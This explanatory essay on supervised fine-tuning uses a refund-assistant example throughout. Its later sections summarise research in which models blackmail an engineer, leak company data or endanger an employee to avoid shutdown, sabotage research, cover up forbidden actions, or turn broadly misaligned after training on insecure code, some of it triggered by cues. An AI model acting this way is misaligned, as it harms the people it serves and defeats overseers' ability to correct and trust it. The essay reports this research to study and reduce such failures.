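A random sample of 600 tickets would keep the real proportions, but only about six would report a fire, an electric shock or an injury. Taking 60 of each of the retailer's ten ticket types would include enough of these reports, but it would make the assistant lean towards refusing in doubtful cases, which is the mistake the retailer most wants to avoid. Four of the types end in a refusal and only two in an approval, so the sample would contain 240 refusals and 120 approvals, whereas in real tickets approvals outnumber refusals by more than two to one.

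The training set below is a compromise.

| Ticket type | Right decision | Past tickets | Left for training | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused goods, within 30 days | Approve | 330 | 264 | 160 |
| Fault within 90 days | Approve | 240 | 192 | 140 |
| Change of mind after 30 days | Decline | 150 | 120 | 60 |
| Fault after 90 days | Decline | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Damage the customer admits causing | Decline | 40 | 32 | 20 |
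| Customer argues with a correct refusal | Decline | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Damage of unknown origin | Escalate | 90 | 72 | 70 |
| Missing facts, such as no order number | Escalate | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Fire, shock or injury | Escalate | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| Two items with different decisions | One decision per item | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 800 | 600 |

The set has 300 approvals and 130 refusals, close to the real ratio. Escalations are deliberately overrepresented, at 23% of examples compared with 15% of real tickets. If a message fits a plain fault and damage of unknown origin equally well, the lowest-loss model would escalate it 33% of the time with this set, compared with 27% with the real proportions. The retailer accepts the extra work this creates for staff.

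The past tickets are 30 examples short across three types, and 22 of the missing examples concern fire, shock or injury. Clerks can search older records first and write the rest. Invented messages tend to be tidier than real ones, so changing the product and the facts in a real ticket is better than starting from nothing. The faults should include some just inside the 90-day limit, some just outside it, and some several years old.

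The retailer can detect a bad mix by counting the model's decisions on the comparison tickets. If the model declines 35 of them and should have declined only 25, the example set probably contains too many refusals, or the wrong ones.

### Who writes the responses

Staff know the policy and the house style but take 12 minutes to write each full reply, while a stronger model takes seconds. OpenAI's guide describes collecting good responses from a large model and training a smaller one on them. Developers of large models do something similar. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase of its own model, Inkling. The third option is on-model output, where the model being trained drafts the replies itself.

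The choice affects the results as well as the cost. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to show one of two traits: concern for animal welfare, or resistance to being shut down. They started from the same responses by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B rewrite them to make the reasons for the trait more explicit. GPT-4.1's rewrites produced the stronger trait in both cases, but they also lowered the model's score more on GPQA, a test of very hard science questions.

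The researchers then tried other rewriters. The untrained model answered 73–74% of the science questions correctly. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67% for the welfare trait and 69% for self-preservation. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative, gave nearly the same results, but with GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet 5 as the rewriter, scores fell to between 57% and 60%. The damage was greater when the student model had assigned the text a lower probability. Using a more capable rewriter doesn't explain the damage, since Qwen3.6-27B's rewrites did little or no extra harm. The pattern fits how the loss works, because improbable tokens have the largest effect on training, whether they carry the lesson or only reflect another model's phrasing. This is only a correlation, though, because the rewriters also differed in other ways.

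The harm was also narrower than the 15-point drop suggests. De la Fuente and Conmy found no clear difference between the two kinds of rewrite on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and both lowered mathematics scores by about the same amount. They tested only text written by other models. Replies written by staff might have the same effect if the model assigns their wording a similarly low probability.

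For the refund assistant, it makes sense to split the writing between the model and staff. Clerks have already chosen the decision and the rule for every ticket, so the model can draft 500 of the 600 replies from those. Checking each draft takes a clerk 2 minutes, or about 17 hours in total. Staff write the other 100 replies in 20 hours, concentrating on the fires, the two-item tickets and the awkward refusals. The model supplies only the wording, so it never labels its own tickets.

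If the trained assistant still sounds like a generic chatbot, the drafts were too similar to what it already wrote, and more of the replies should come from staff. If it fails at tasks it could do before, such as adding up two partial refunds, the borrowed wording may be the cause.

### What to mix in

Mixing in ordinary material can prevent much of this damage. In a second experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained the larger Qwen3-32B on 9,963 responses that Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote from a philosophical outlook centred on impermanence. Such training should make a model less inclined to protect itself at others' expense. To measure this, they averaged how often the model chose murder and how often it chose exfiltration (secretly copying data out of a system) in simulated scenarios. They also added 2,956 of Qwen3-32B's own answers to everyday instructions unrelated to the outlook, which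 made up about 23% of the combined training set.

| Training | Science questions right | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Opus responses only | 48% | 2–3% |
| Both kinds, mixed from the start | 69% | 4% |
| Opus responses first, the model's own afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Mixing the material in from the start kept nearly all of both the science score and the new behaviour. Adding it afterwards restored the score but undid the behaviour. The last row comes from a separate earlier run, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but the difference between runs is unlikely to explain a gap between 4% and 41%. Later ordinary training can erase what a model has learned, and a retailer faces this problem again each time it updates its assistant.

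It also mattered who wrote the added answers. When Claude Sonnet answered the same everyday instructions, the model scored 39% on the science questions, compared with 72% when it was trained on its own answers. This was a single run, but it suggests that the benefit comes from training the model on its own way of writing and not from extra variety in the prompts.

Much of the lost score came from questions the model never finished. In one run trained only on Opus responses, it reached a final answer on about 71% of questions, compared with 98% for the original model and 96% with mixing. The researchers also tried excluding from the loss the 5% of Opus tokens to which Qwen3-32B assigned the lowest probability. This change alone raised the science score from about 50% to 63%, while harmful choices stayed at 4%. This is the best evidence in the paper that training on improbable tokens lowers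 the score.

The retailer can use the same method with 180 general examples, 23% of a set of 780. The model answers them before any training, so they take almost no staff time. The prompts could include summarising a delivery note, translating a message or explaining how to descale a kettle. Too many general examples would weaken the training on refunds, and the retailer would see the model's decisions drift back towards those it made before training. De la Fuente and Conmy also warn that the mixture may protect reasoning on general prompts but leave it weaker on prompts like those in the main training set. They didn't test this, so the retailer's checks should include a few refund tickets that need careful reasoning.

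### Examples that the model fails to learn

A model can fail to learn some of its training examples even as its loss falls. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on the models' own training examples. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% remained unlearned after the training loss had settled.

Most of the labels were free text, so the researchers turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the labelled response as one option and plausible wrong answers as the others. A model trained to explain deep learning, for instance, had to pick the description based on neural networks over three alternatives. They ran each question five times and counted an example as unlearned if the model never chose correctly.

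This test is weak because it measures recognition, whereas SFT trains the model to write. A model could write a perfect refund reply and still pick the wrong letter, or pick the right letter without being able to write the reply. The result also depends on how plausible the wrong options are. A model guessing at random among four options would have a 76% chance of being right at least once in five tries, so many examples it knew nothing about would count as learned. The 15.3% figure is therefore a rough indication that the problem is common. The retailer can test the refund assistant more directly, because its output contains one of three decisions. It can run all 600 training tickets through the finished model and count the mismatched decisions.

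Xue and colleagues sorted the unlearned examples into five causes, whose shares add up to 78%.

| Cause | Share | A case in the refund set | What the researchers tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model lacks the necessary knowledge | 18.7% | The guarantee on an own-brand kettle | More pretraining on background documents |
| Later examples overwrite earlier ones | 17.4% | The file lists all the refusals first | Shuffling, and repeating examples on which accuracy drops |
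| Too little training on rare or complex patterns | 14.6% | Two items with different decisions | More passes, until results on held-out data stop improving |
| Training examples contradict each other | 14.1% | Two similar cracked screens with different labels | Removing wrong examples and keeping conflicting ones in separate batches |
| The examples contradict what the model learned in pretraining | 13.2% | A 90-day limit where the model expects a year | More pretraining on background documents |

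Each remedy improved results, which supports the diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because extra relevant text might help whatever the cause. Shuffling takes the least work. Combined with repetition, it raised a measure of overlap with the labelled summaries from 0.41 to 0.53 on the first tenth of a training set, while the score on the last tenth barely changed. For contradictions, removing wrong examples raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1.5 points, and also separating the batches brought the gain to 2.8. The retailer can do better by settling which label is right. The mismatches on its training tickets are a good place to look for contradictions that earlier checks missed.

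### Facts the model does not know

Longer training hardly helps with missing knowledge. On a set of medical questions, Xue and colleagues increased the number of passes from two to ten, and the share the model learned rose only from 65.3% to 66.8%. More pretraining on background documents, followed by the same SFT, raised it to 82.1%.

Training for too long can also do harm. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues asked a Google model factual questions many times before fine-tuning it, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts. The copies learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and as they learned the unknown facts, they began to give wrong answers to questions that the original model could answer.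 Stopping early avoided most of the harm, because the copies had not yet learned many of the unknown facts.

A likely explanation is that examples reinforce whatever they have in common. Suppose 50 example replies each state the guarantee period for a different product. The periods differ, but each reply makes the model more likely to state a definite period. When the model is then asked about a product outside the set, it is more likely to give a figure, but that figure is no more likely to be right.

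Xue and colleagues studied failure to learn rather than invention, but the two findings support the same advice. Facts new to the model take the most training to fit, and that extra training caused the damage in the 2024 experiment. The retailer should check the replies for facts found only in company records. It can put those facts in the prompt, during both training and use, so that the model learns to copy a guarantee period from the product record. Where the record is missing, the training reply should say that staff will check.

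### When to stop

One pass through the examples may leave rare cases unlearned, and many passes encourage the model to memorise wording and unknown facts. Google Cloud's service sets a default number of passes according to the size of the training set. OpenAI's saves a usable copy of the model after each pass and keeps the last three, so a customer can go back to one from before the model began to memorise. Because the loss on held-out examples is a poor guide to when to stop, the retailer should compare the saved copies by their decisions. Its results might look like this:

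| Passes | Training tickets right, of 600 | Comparison tickets right, of 100 | Wrong refusals among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 498 | 82 | 5 |
| 2 | 558 | 90 | 2 |
| 3 | 582 | 91 | 2 |
| 4 | 594 | 89 | 4 |

One pass is clearly too few. After four, the model fits its training tickets almost perfectly but does slightly worse on the comparison tickets. This is a typical sign of memorising, though a difference of two tickets could be luck. The copies from the second and third passes do almost equally well on the comparison tickets. To choose between them, the retailer could look at the 24 additional training tickets that the model got right after the third pass. If they are mostly fires and two-item tickets, the extra pass was worth it. If they are ordinary returns with odd labels, the model has probably started to memorise mistakes, and the second copy is the safer choice.

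### Loss of variety

Even well-timed training tends to make a model's responses more alike. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models on a public set of instructions and measured how much several responses to the same prompt overlapped in words and phrases, on a scale from 0 to 100. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, overlap rose from 12.7 to 44.5 on short writing tasks and from 11.4 to 22.5 on stories. Overlap rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was on stories, where Qwen-3-8B kept trying to reason step by step because of its earlier training.

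Quality rose at the same time. The average score that a judge model gave Mistral on the short tasks went from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5, so some of the lost variety was probably just rambling.

Standard SFT narrows responses partly because each prompt usually comes with a single labelled response, and the loss doesn't reward other good ones. Klypa and Cherednichenko suggest that responses also narrow because the model neglects rare patterns in the training set and forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. They tested a loss for each of these two causes and one that combined them. The combined loss cut Mistral's overlap on the short tasks from 44.5 to 21.2, with quality at 4.0. This fits their explanation, but any loss that keeps a model from becoming too confident would probably increase variety.

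Varied responses are useful when software can check several attempts and keep the best. On one set of mathematics problems, the combined loss raised a 7-billion-parameter model's chance of getting at least one attempt right from 30.9% to 38.6%, but the average attempt got no better. Variety is also useful to a company that plans to follow SFT with reinforcement learning, which needs different responses to compare.

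The refund assistant needs no variety in its decisions and only a little in its wording, so that a customer who writes three times doesn't get the same apology three times. Staff can check this by generating ten replies to one message and comparing them. If all ten open with the same sentence, a copy of the model saved earlier in training may do better, or the training set could include two or three good replies to the same ticket.

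### Hosted services in late 2026

The retailer has to choose a service before anyone drafts replies, because a draft is on-model only if the model that will be trained wrote it. The services differ mainly in which models they can train:

- **Google.** In August 2026, Google Cloud still offered supervised tuning of its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* also covers open models such as Llama 3.1.
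- **Amazon.** AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models, several versions of Llama 3, and Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from 2024. A second Amazon service added Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Nano in June, as AWS's *SageMaker AI now supports serverless fine-tuning for NVIDIA Nemotron models* (2026) announced. It offers both SFT and reinforcement learning.
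- **Thinking Machines.** InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a service for training open-weight models, from small ones to very large ones, through short Python programs. Inkling has been available on it since July, according to Axios.

OpenAI is a poor choice even for customers who still have access, because its fine-tuned models stop working when it retires their base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. According to its *Deprecations*, it had already scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, the only other model in the SFT guide, for removal in October. New training jobs end on 6 January, so a customer who trained a model on 5 January could use it for nine days.

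This risk is lower with an open-weight model, provided the service lets the retailer download what it has trained. The retailer can reuse the staff's decisions with any later model. But 680 of the 780 responses use the old model's wording, so the retailer should have the new model redraft those 680.

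## Where the examples leave the intended behaviour open

Even if all 600 of the retailer's training labels are right and the assistant learns every one, the retailer still won't know how the assistant will treat a message unlike those 600, because several behaviours fit the same examples equally well. Researchers call this underspecification, and collecting more tickets of the same kinds doesn't fix it.

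### Many policies fit the same tickets

The training set covers ten ticket types, but customers will write about other things. For example, a manufacturer might recall a toaster, a replacement kettle might break 100 days after the original arrived but only 20 days after the replacement did, or a customer might want to return an order that her father placed shortly before he died. If there are ten such kinds of case, and the assistant can approve, decline or escalate each kind, then 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies agree on all 600 examples but differ from one another on at least one of the ten kinds.

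Fine-tuning computes its loss only on the training examples, so models following any of these policies could reach the same loss, but training produces just one of them. Because the same weights produce every answer, examples about kettles and cracked screens also shift the answer about the recalled toaster. That answer depends on the model's starting weights and on chance factors such as the order of the examples. A model whose pretraining included thousands of shops' returns policies will probably lean towards what those shops usually do.

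These leanings mostly help. No example shows the assistant that customers called Priya and Paul have the same rights, and a model that needed such an example would be useless. LIMA's 1,000 examples could produce a general assistant only because the pretrained model filled the gaps sensibly. The leanings cause trouble where the retailer's practice differs from the usual one, and the retailer finds out only when a message arrives that the possible policies would handle differently. Its 200 withheld tickets come from the same records as the training set and rarely include such a message, so a model could score 91 out of 100 whether its policy is good or bad.

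D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found this problem in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They compare it to a set of equations with too many unknowns. For example, x + y = 10 is true of 3 and 7 as well as 5 and 5. They trained the same systems repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. The resulting models did equally well on ordinary held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour.

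Models can also fail on new inputs because the training data contains a misleading clue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The retailer's equivalent would be a note saying "courier claim opened", which clerks add after approving a refund. Every model trained on tickets with that note would learn to use it and do worse on new messages, which don't have it. Underspecified models, however, fail in different ways. The retailer could fine-tune three copies with different random seeds and compare their answers to odd messages. Any disagreement would point to cases that the examples leave open. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the examples settle a case, since all three copies start from the same pretrained model and share its tendencies.

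### Identical labels, different values

If the model's starting point determines what the labels leave open, then changing the starting point should change what the model learns from the same labels. Li, Wichers and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). A Model Spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they added a stage that trains the model on synthetic documents about the spec.

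Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a small pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. A person with those preferences might value affordable things, or American things, or simply like cream cheese. The researchers had first trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to America. After fine-tuning, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

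Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the labels did contribute, but they strengthened whichever value the documents had supplied. The documents were unusually direct because they gave a reason for the exact preferences in the labels. Ordinary pretraining text will seldom steer a model so firmly. Even so, nobody could have predicted from the cheese conversations alone which values the model would adopt.

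Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, the model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by leaking company data or endangering an employee. The test was well out of distribution, because the fine-tuning examples were single questions and answers with no email or tools. The spec included an explanation of how fear of being shut down can distort judgement.

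| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The difference between the last two rows is large for Qwen2.5 and modest for Qwen3. It also depends on the number of conversations, which Li and colleagues varied from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3-32B, conversations with reasoning eventually caught up with the method that used documents. Both methods brought harmful actions so close to zero that the test could no longer measure a difference between them. In that case, the documents cut the labelled data needed by a factor of about ten, but labels alone could achieve the same result. This reduction required 41 million tokens of documents.

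The documents may also make the behaviour last longer. When de la Fuente and Conmy further trained two of the released Qwen3 models on harmless general examples, the model previously trained only on conversations lost up to 88% of its improvement, while the one also trained on documents lost up to 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a spec with the same five rules. One listed only the rules, the second explained the reason for each, and the third divided them into many detailed sub-rules. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions, but explanations did more to reduce how often the model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules.

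The retailer is unlikely to commission 41 million tokens of text about kettles, but it already has a labelling guide with a reason beside each rule. It can put those rules and reasons in the prompt, both in training and in use. Li and colleagues did not test this substitute, but it gives the model some of the same information at almost no cost.

### When the lesson stays too narrow

A model can also learn a behaviour from the examples but rarely apply it to other kinds of request. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this with a deliberately trivial behaviour, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 150 elementary maths problems with worked solutions that did this, then asked it for gift ideas, facts, technical help and other things unrelated to maths. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers.

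"Box every answer" and "box maths answers" fit the 150 examples equally well, and the model mostly learned the narrower rule. Most people would prefer that rule, but the researchers meant boxing to stand in for behaviour a company wants everywhere, such as a customer-service assistant always naming the company it works for.

They then began every training response with a sentence in which the model stated that it always boxes its final answer. With no other change, boxing on the other questions rose to 94.5%. It reached 97.4% when the researchers excluded the boxed answers from the loss, so the model did not need direct training on the box. The model probably learns to write the sentence and then continues in a way that agrees with it.

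That can't be the whole explanation, because a sentence that had nothing to do with boxes also worked. With "This is one question from a larger set of problems" at the start of each response, the model boxed 62.5% of its answers to the other questions. A sentence about putting full effort into every question gave 44.5%, and several others gave between 21.5% and 24.7%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this, but they suspect that the 62.5% sentence encourages the model to treat any request as a problem with a formatted answer. Another possibility is that any fixed opening, once learned, cues the rest of the trained pattern. Either way, a company can't tell from a sentence's meaning how far it will spread a behaviour.

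The retailer may have made this problem worse by including 180 general examples with answers the model wrote before any training. If the refund replies all end with the shop's name and the general answers don't, the set now explicitly teaches the model to name the shop only in refund replies. If the retailer wants its name on every reply, it has to add the name to the general examples too.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

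Anthropic met the same problem in its own products, with far more at stake. In tests with fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company investigated this behaviour and what it tried in response.

They concluded that the blackmail came from a gap in the existing safety examples, not from anything those examples had taught. Nearly all the examples were chats, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own with tools such as email. Without relevant training, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which suggests that the effect of the safety training depended partly on the model playing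 the character called Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether a model would resort to blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. To demonstrate the right behaviour, they generated scenarios much like these tests, each offering the model an unethical way to reach its goal, and trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not take that option. Its average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

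They then generated new transcripts with instructions added to the prompt that encouraged careful thought about ethics, honesty and human oversight, and removed those instructions before training. The model in the new transcripts made the same choice as before but also discussed why the alternative would be wrong. Training on these transcripts reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

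| Fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Correct choices in cases like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct choices with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

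In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma. For example, they could reach a reasonable goal by getting round some oversight. The assistant helps them think it through, but has no tools and takes no actions. These examples resemble the tests much less than the other sets do, yet training on them matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on them also did best overall on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour.

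Performance on the audit matters more than the last few percentage points on the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included cases like the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not. Training on test-like cases had therefore made the tests a worse guide to the model's general behaviour.

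It is less certain that the reasons made the difference. In the last step of preparing the advice, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's written constitution. When they left out this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%. But the rewrite could change anything in the response, so it may have improved more than the reasons. De la Fuente and Conmy made a closer comparison using advice about animals. Two versions of a training response both recommended moving a harmless spider outdoors, but one mentioned that the spider might be able to suffer and the other that moving it avoids a mess. Models trained on the versions about suffering showed more concern for animals on new prompts. However, the score measured how much concern the model expressed, and practice at mentioning suffering would raise it even if the model's recommendations stayed the same.

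Anthropic's other methods also used more than demonstrations. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding unused tools and more varied instructions to otherwise ordinary safety conversations gave a small further gain, presumably because the model could no longer learn to link the intended behaviour to the absence of tools. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited number of scenarios, that they don't fully understand why several of the methods work, and that other companies may get different results.

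For the refund assistant, a stated reason helps in a more mechanical way. Suppose the examples again include no old appliances, and a customer asks for a refund on a three-year-old toaster. If every training reply only grants the refund, nothing discourages the model from granting this one. If every reply begins "Because the fault appeared within 90 days of delivery", the model has to mention the 90 days first, and it has learned from pretraining that three years is longer. It could still write the false sentence and approve the refund. The reason must come before the decision to influence it, because a model writes from left to right. If the assistant only outputs a category, the retailer should have it write the rule number and the relevant dates before the word "approve".

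### When the lesson spreads too far

In the best-known case of excessive generalisation, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models in 2025 on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

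Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code, and the models behaved normally. In the other, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Those models showed no broad misalignment either. The labelled outputs were identical to the harmful ones, so the code alone can't have caused the misalignment. The requests changed what kind of assistant would plausibly write that code, because secretly adding a flaw to a stranger's program suggests malice in a way that giving one to a teacher who asked for it does not.

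This supports an explanation based on character, like the one Marks and colleagues gave for the model that learned archaic bird names. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides direct evidence for it. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity, present before any fine-tuning, that they associated with a persona. Blocking that pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model with no fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. They also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse. Accidental labelling errors do less harm when scattered, but consistently harmful answers across many subjects fit a harmful character better than they fit any one subject.

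*Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites work that found that a broadly misaligned solution is more stable and has a lower loss than one confined to the training task. It makes sense that the broad solution would be easier to learn when the examples are all about code, because a model that writes bad code but behaves well elsewhere has to learn an extra condition, and no example rewards it for doing so. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists another proposal, that models store overlapping features, so strengthening one also strengthens others that share its space.

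These accounts may all be partly right. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that each draws on different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against each other. It also reports that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, so the percentages in this field are rough. The kind of harm also varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations.

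None of these experiments used refund tickets, and an ordinary set of tickets with a few wrong refusals is very different from 6,000 examples of sabotage. The risk would be greater for a company that chose replies because they wore customers down. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports a milder version of the effect, in which a model trained to take one deliberately chosen, harmless-looking stance picked up a broader, unintended ideology.

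If the model learns the broad lesson because the examples contain nothing outside code, adding ordinary examples from other subjects should reduce the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that it does, but that some remains in contexts that resemble the bad examples.

| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | A cue from the training data | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
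| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat (GPT-4o) | below 0.4% | Instruction to answer as a piece of Python code | 22.3% |
| The same (GPT-4.1) | below 2.1% | The same | 31.2% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% | Boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 8.7% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats (GPT-4o) | near zero | Instruction to answer as a piece of Python code | 0.4% |
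| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | near zero | A note that the answer is for a class | 7.1% |

In the mixed sets, the helpful examples supplied the missing cases, so the models learned a narrower rule, which was to behave badly only where the bad examples did. All of these models would have passed an ordinary safety test. The last row also qualifies the result of the teaching comparison, although GPT-4o showed almost no such effect there.

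### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes a developer knows that a training set contains bad behaviour but can't remove all of it. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour expected, such as that the assistant is malicious or that exploiting a loophole is allowed in this task. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

The size of the gradient may be one reason why this should work. Suppose the model gives an insecure line of code a probability of 0.05 under an ordinary prompt. The gradient pushing up the line's score is then 0.95. If an instruction asking for insecure code has already raised the probability to 0.70, the gradient is only 0.30, and the instruction explains why the code is insecure. Training should therefore change the model's character less.

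Tan and colleagues found in 2025 that telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant reduced emergent misalignment on the standard questions. Anthropic has used a form of inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models. But Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the instruction, even slightly, could bring the bad behaviour back. After training with the "malicious, evil" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the prompt described it as a direct, honest assistant. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model.

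Another of their experiments used a set containing 90 innocuous answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as those 90 examples. The researchers then trained ten models with an instruction in the prompt to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They set aside one model that still took on the persona without the instruction, and seven of the others did so in at most 1% of responses. The rate was close to 100% when the instruction was put back in the prompt, and it was still substantial when the prompt said never to adopt unexpected characters. When the prompt told the models to be funny when roleplaying, the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models that differed only in their random seeds, a pattern that D'Amour and colleagues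 had described six years earlier.

Training a model on its own output reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. After GPT-4.1 was trained on obviously wrong trivia answers that it had written itself under an inoculation prompt, prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer triggered misalignment. The exact training prompt still triggered it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers.

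The retailer has little use for inoculation, since it can correct the replies it knows to be wrong. But it can use the same principle for replies that were right for a reason missing from the ticket. Suppose head office told clerks to accept late returns every January, and 25 of the training tickets are from January. Without that information, the clerks appear to be ignoring the 30-day limit. If the retailer adds a line to those 25 prompts saying that the January extension applies, the model can learn to grant late returns when the line is present. The retailer should then check that the assistant does not also grant them when a customer merely mentions January.

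### Can better examples close the gap?

The optimistic view is that models generalise badly because the examples are too few, too uniform or too poorly explained, and that better data will fix this. Anthropic's results with 3 million tokens of advice are good evidence for this view, and so is the fact that conversations with reasoning eventually caught up on Qwen3-32B. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) adds evidence from a wider range of faults. In the study, AI agents designed training methods and data to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

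*Broadening the training set for alignment* explains what "better" might mean, using a fork-recognition network that the essay's author once worked on. If the training pictures show forks with three and five tines, a fork with four lies between known cases, and a network that has learned well should recognise it. A fork with six tines is just beyond them. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far from anything in the set. The essay recommends adding examples at the edges, deciding carefully how to label them, and varying irrelevant details so that the model learns to ignore them. In the retailer's case, examples of faults at 80 and 100 days help the model handle one at 92 days, but they do little to help it with the recalled toaster.

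On a pessimistic view, no finite set of labels can fully specify the intended behaviour, because some cases will always be left open, and the untested ones may be the most important. Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic, gives this view some support in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The article is dated 3 December, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions actual incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. The article explains his team's priorities and doesn't report an experiment, but by then Anthropic had been applying the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to its models for months.

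The pessimists are right that labelled examples leave the intended behaviour open. Labelling another thousand kettles would not narrow the 59,049 refund policies to one, and labelling the ten missing kinds of case would still leave another kind unlabelled. Written rules and staff training have the same limitation, but staff handle new cases tolerably well because they understand what the rules are for. The optimists' best results work in a similar way. In the cheese experiment, the boxing experiment and Anthropic's advice conversations, the largest gains came from text that conveyed a rule or a reason rather than from further demonstrations of the same choice.

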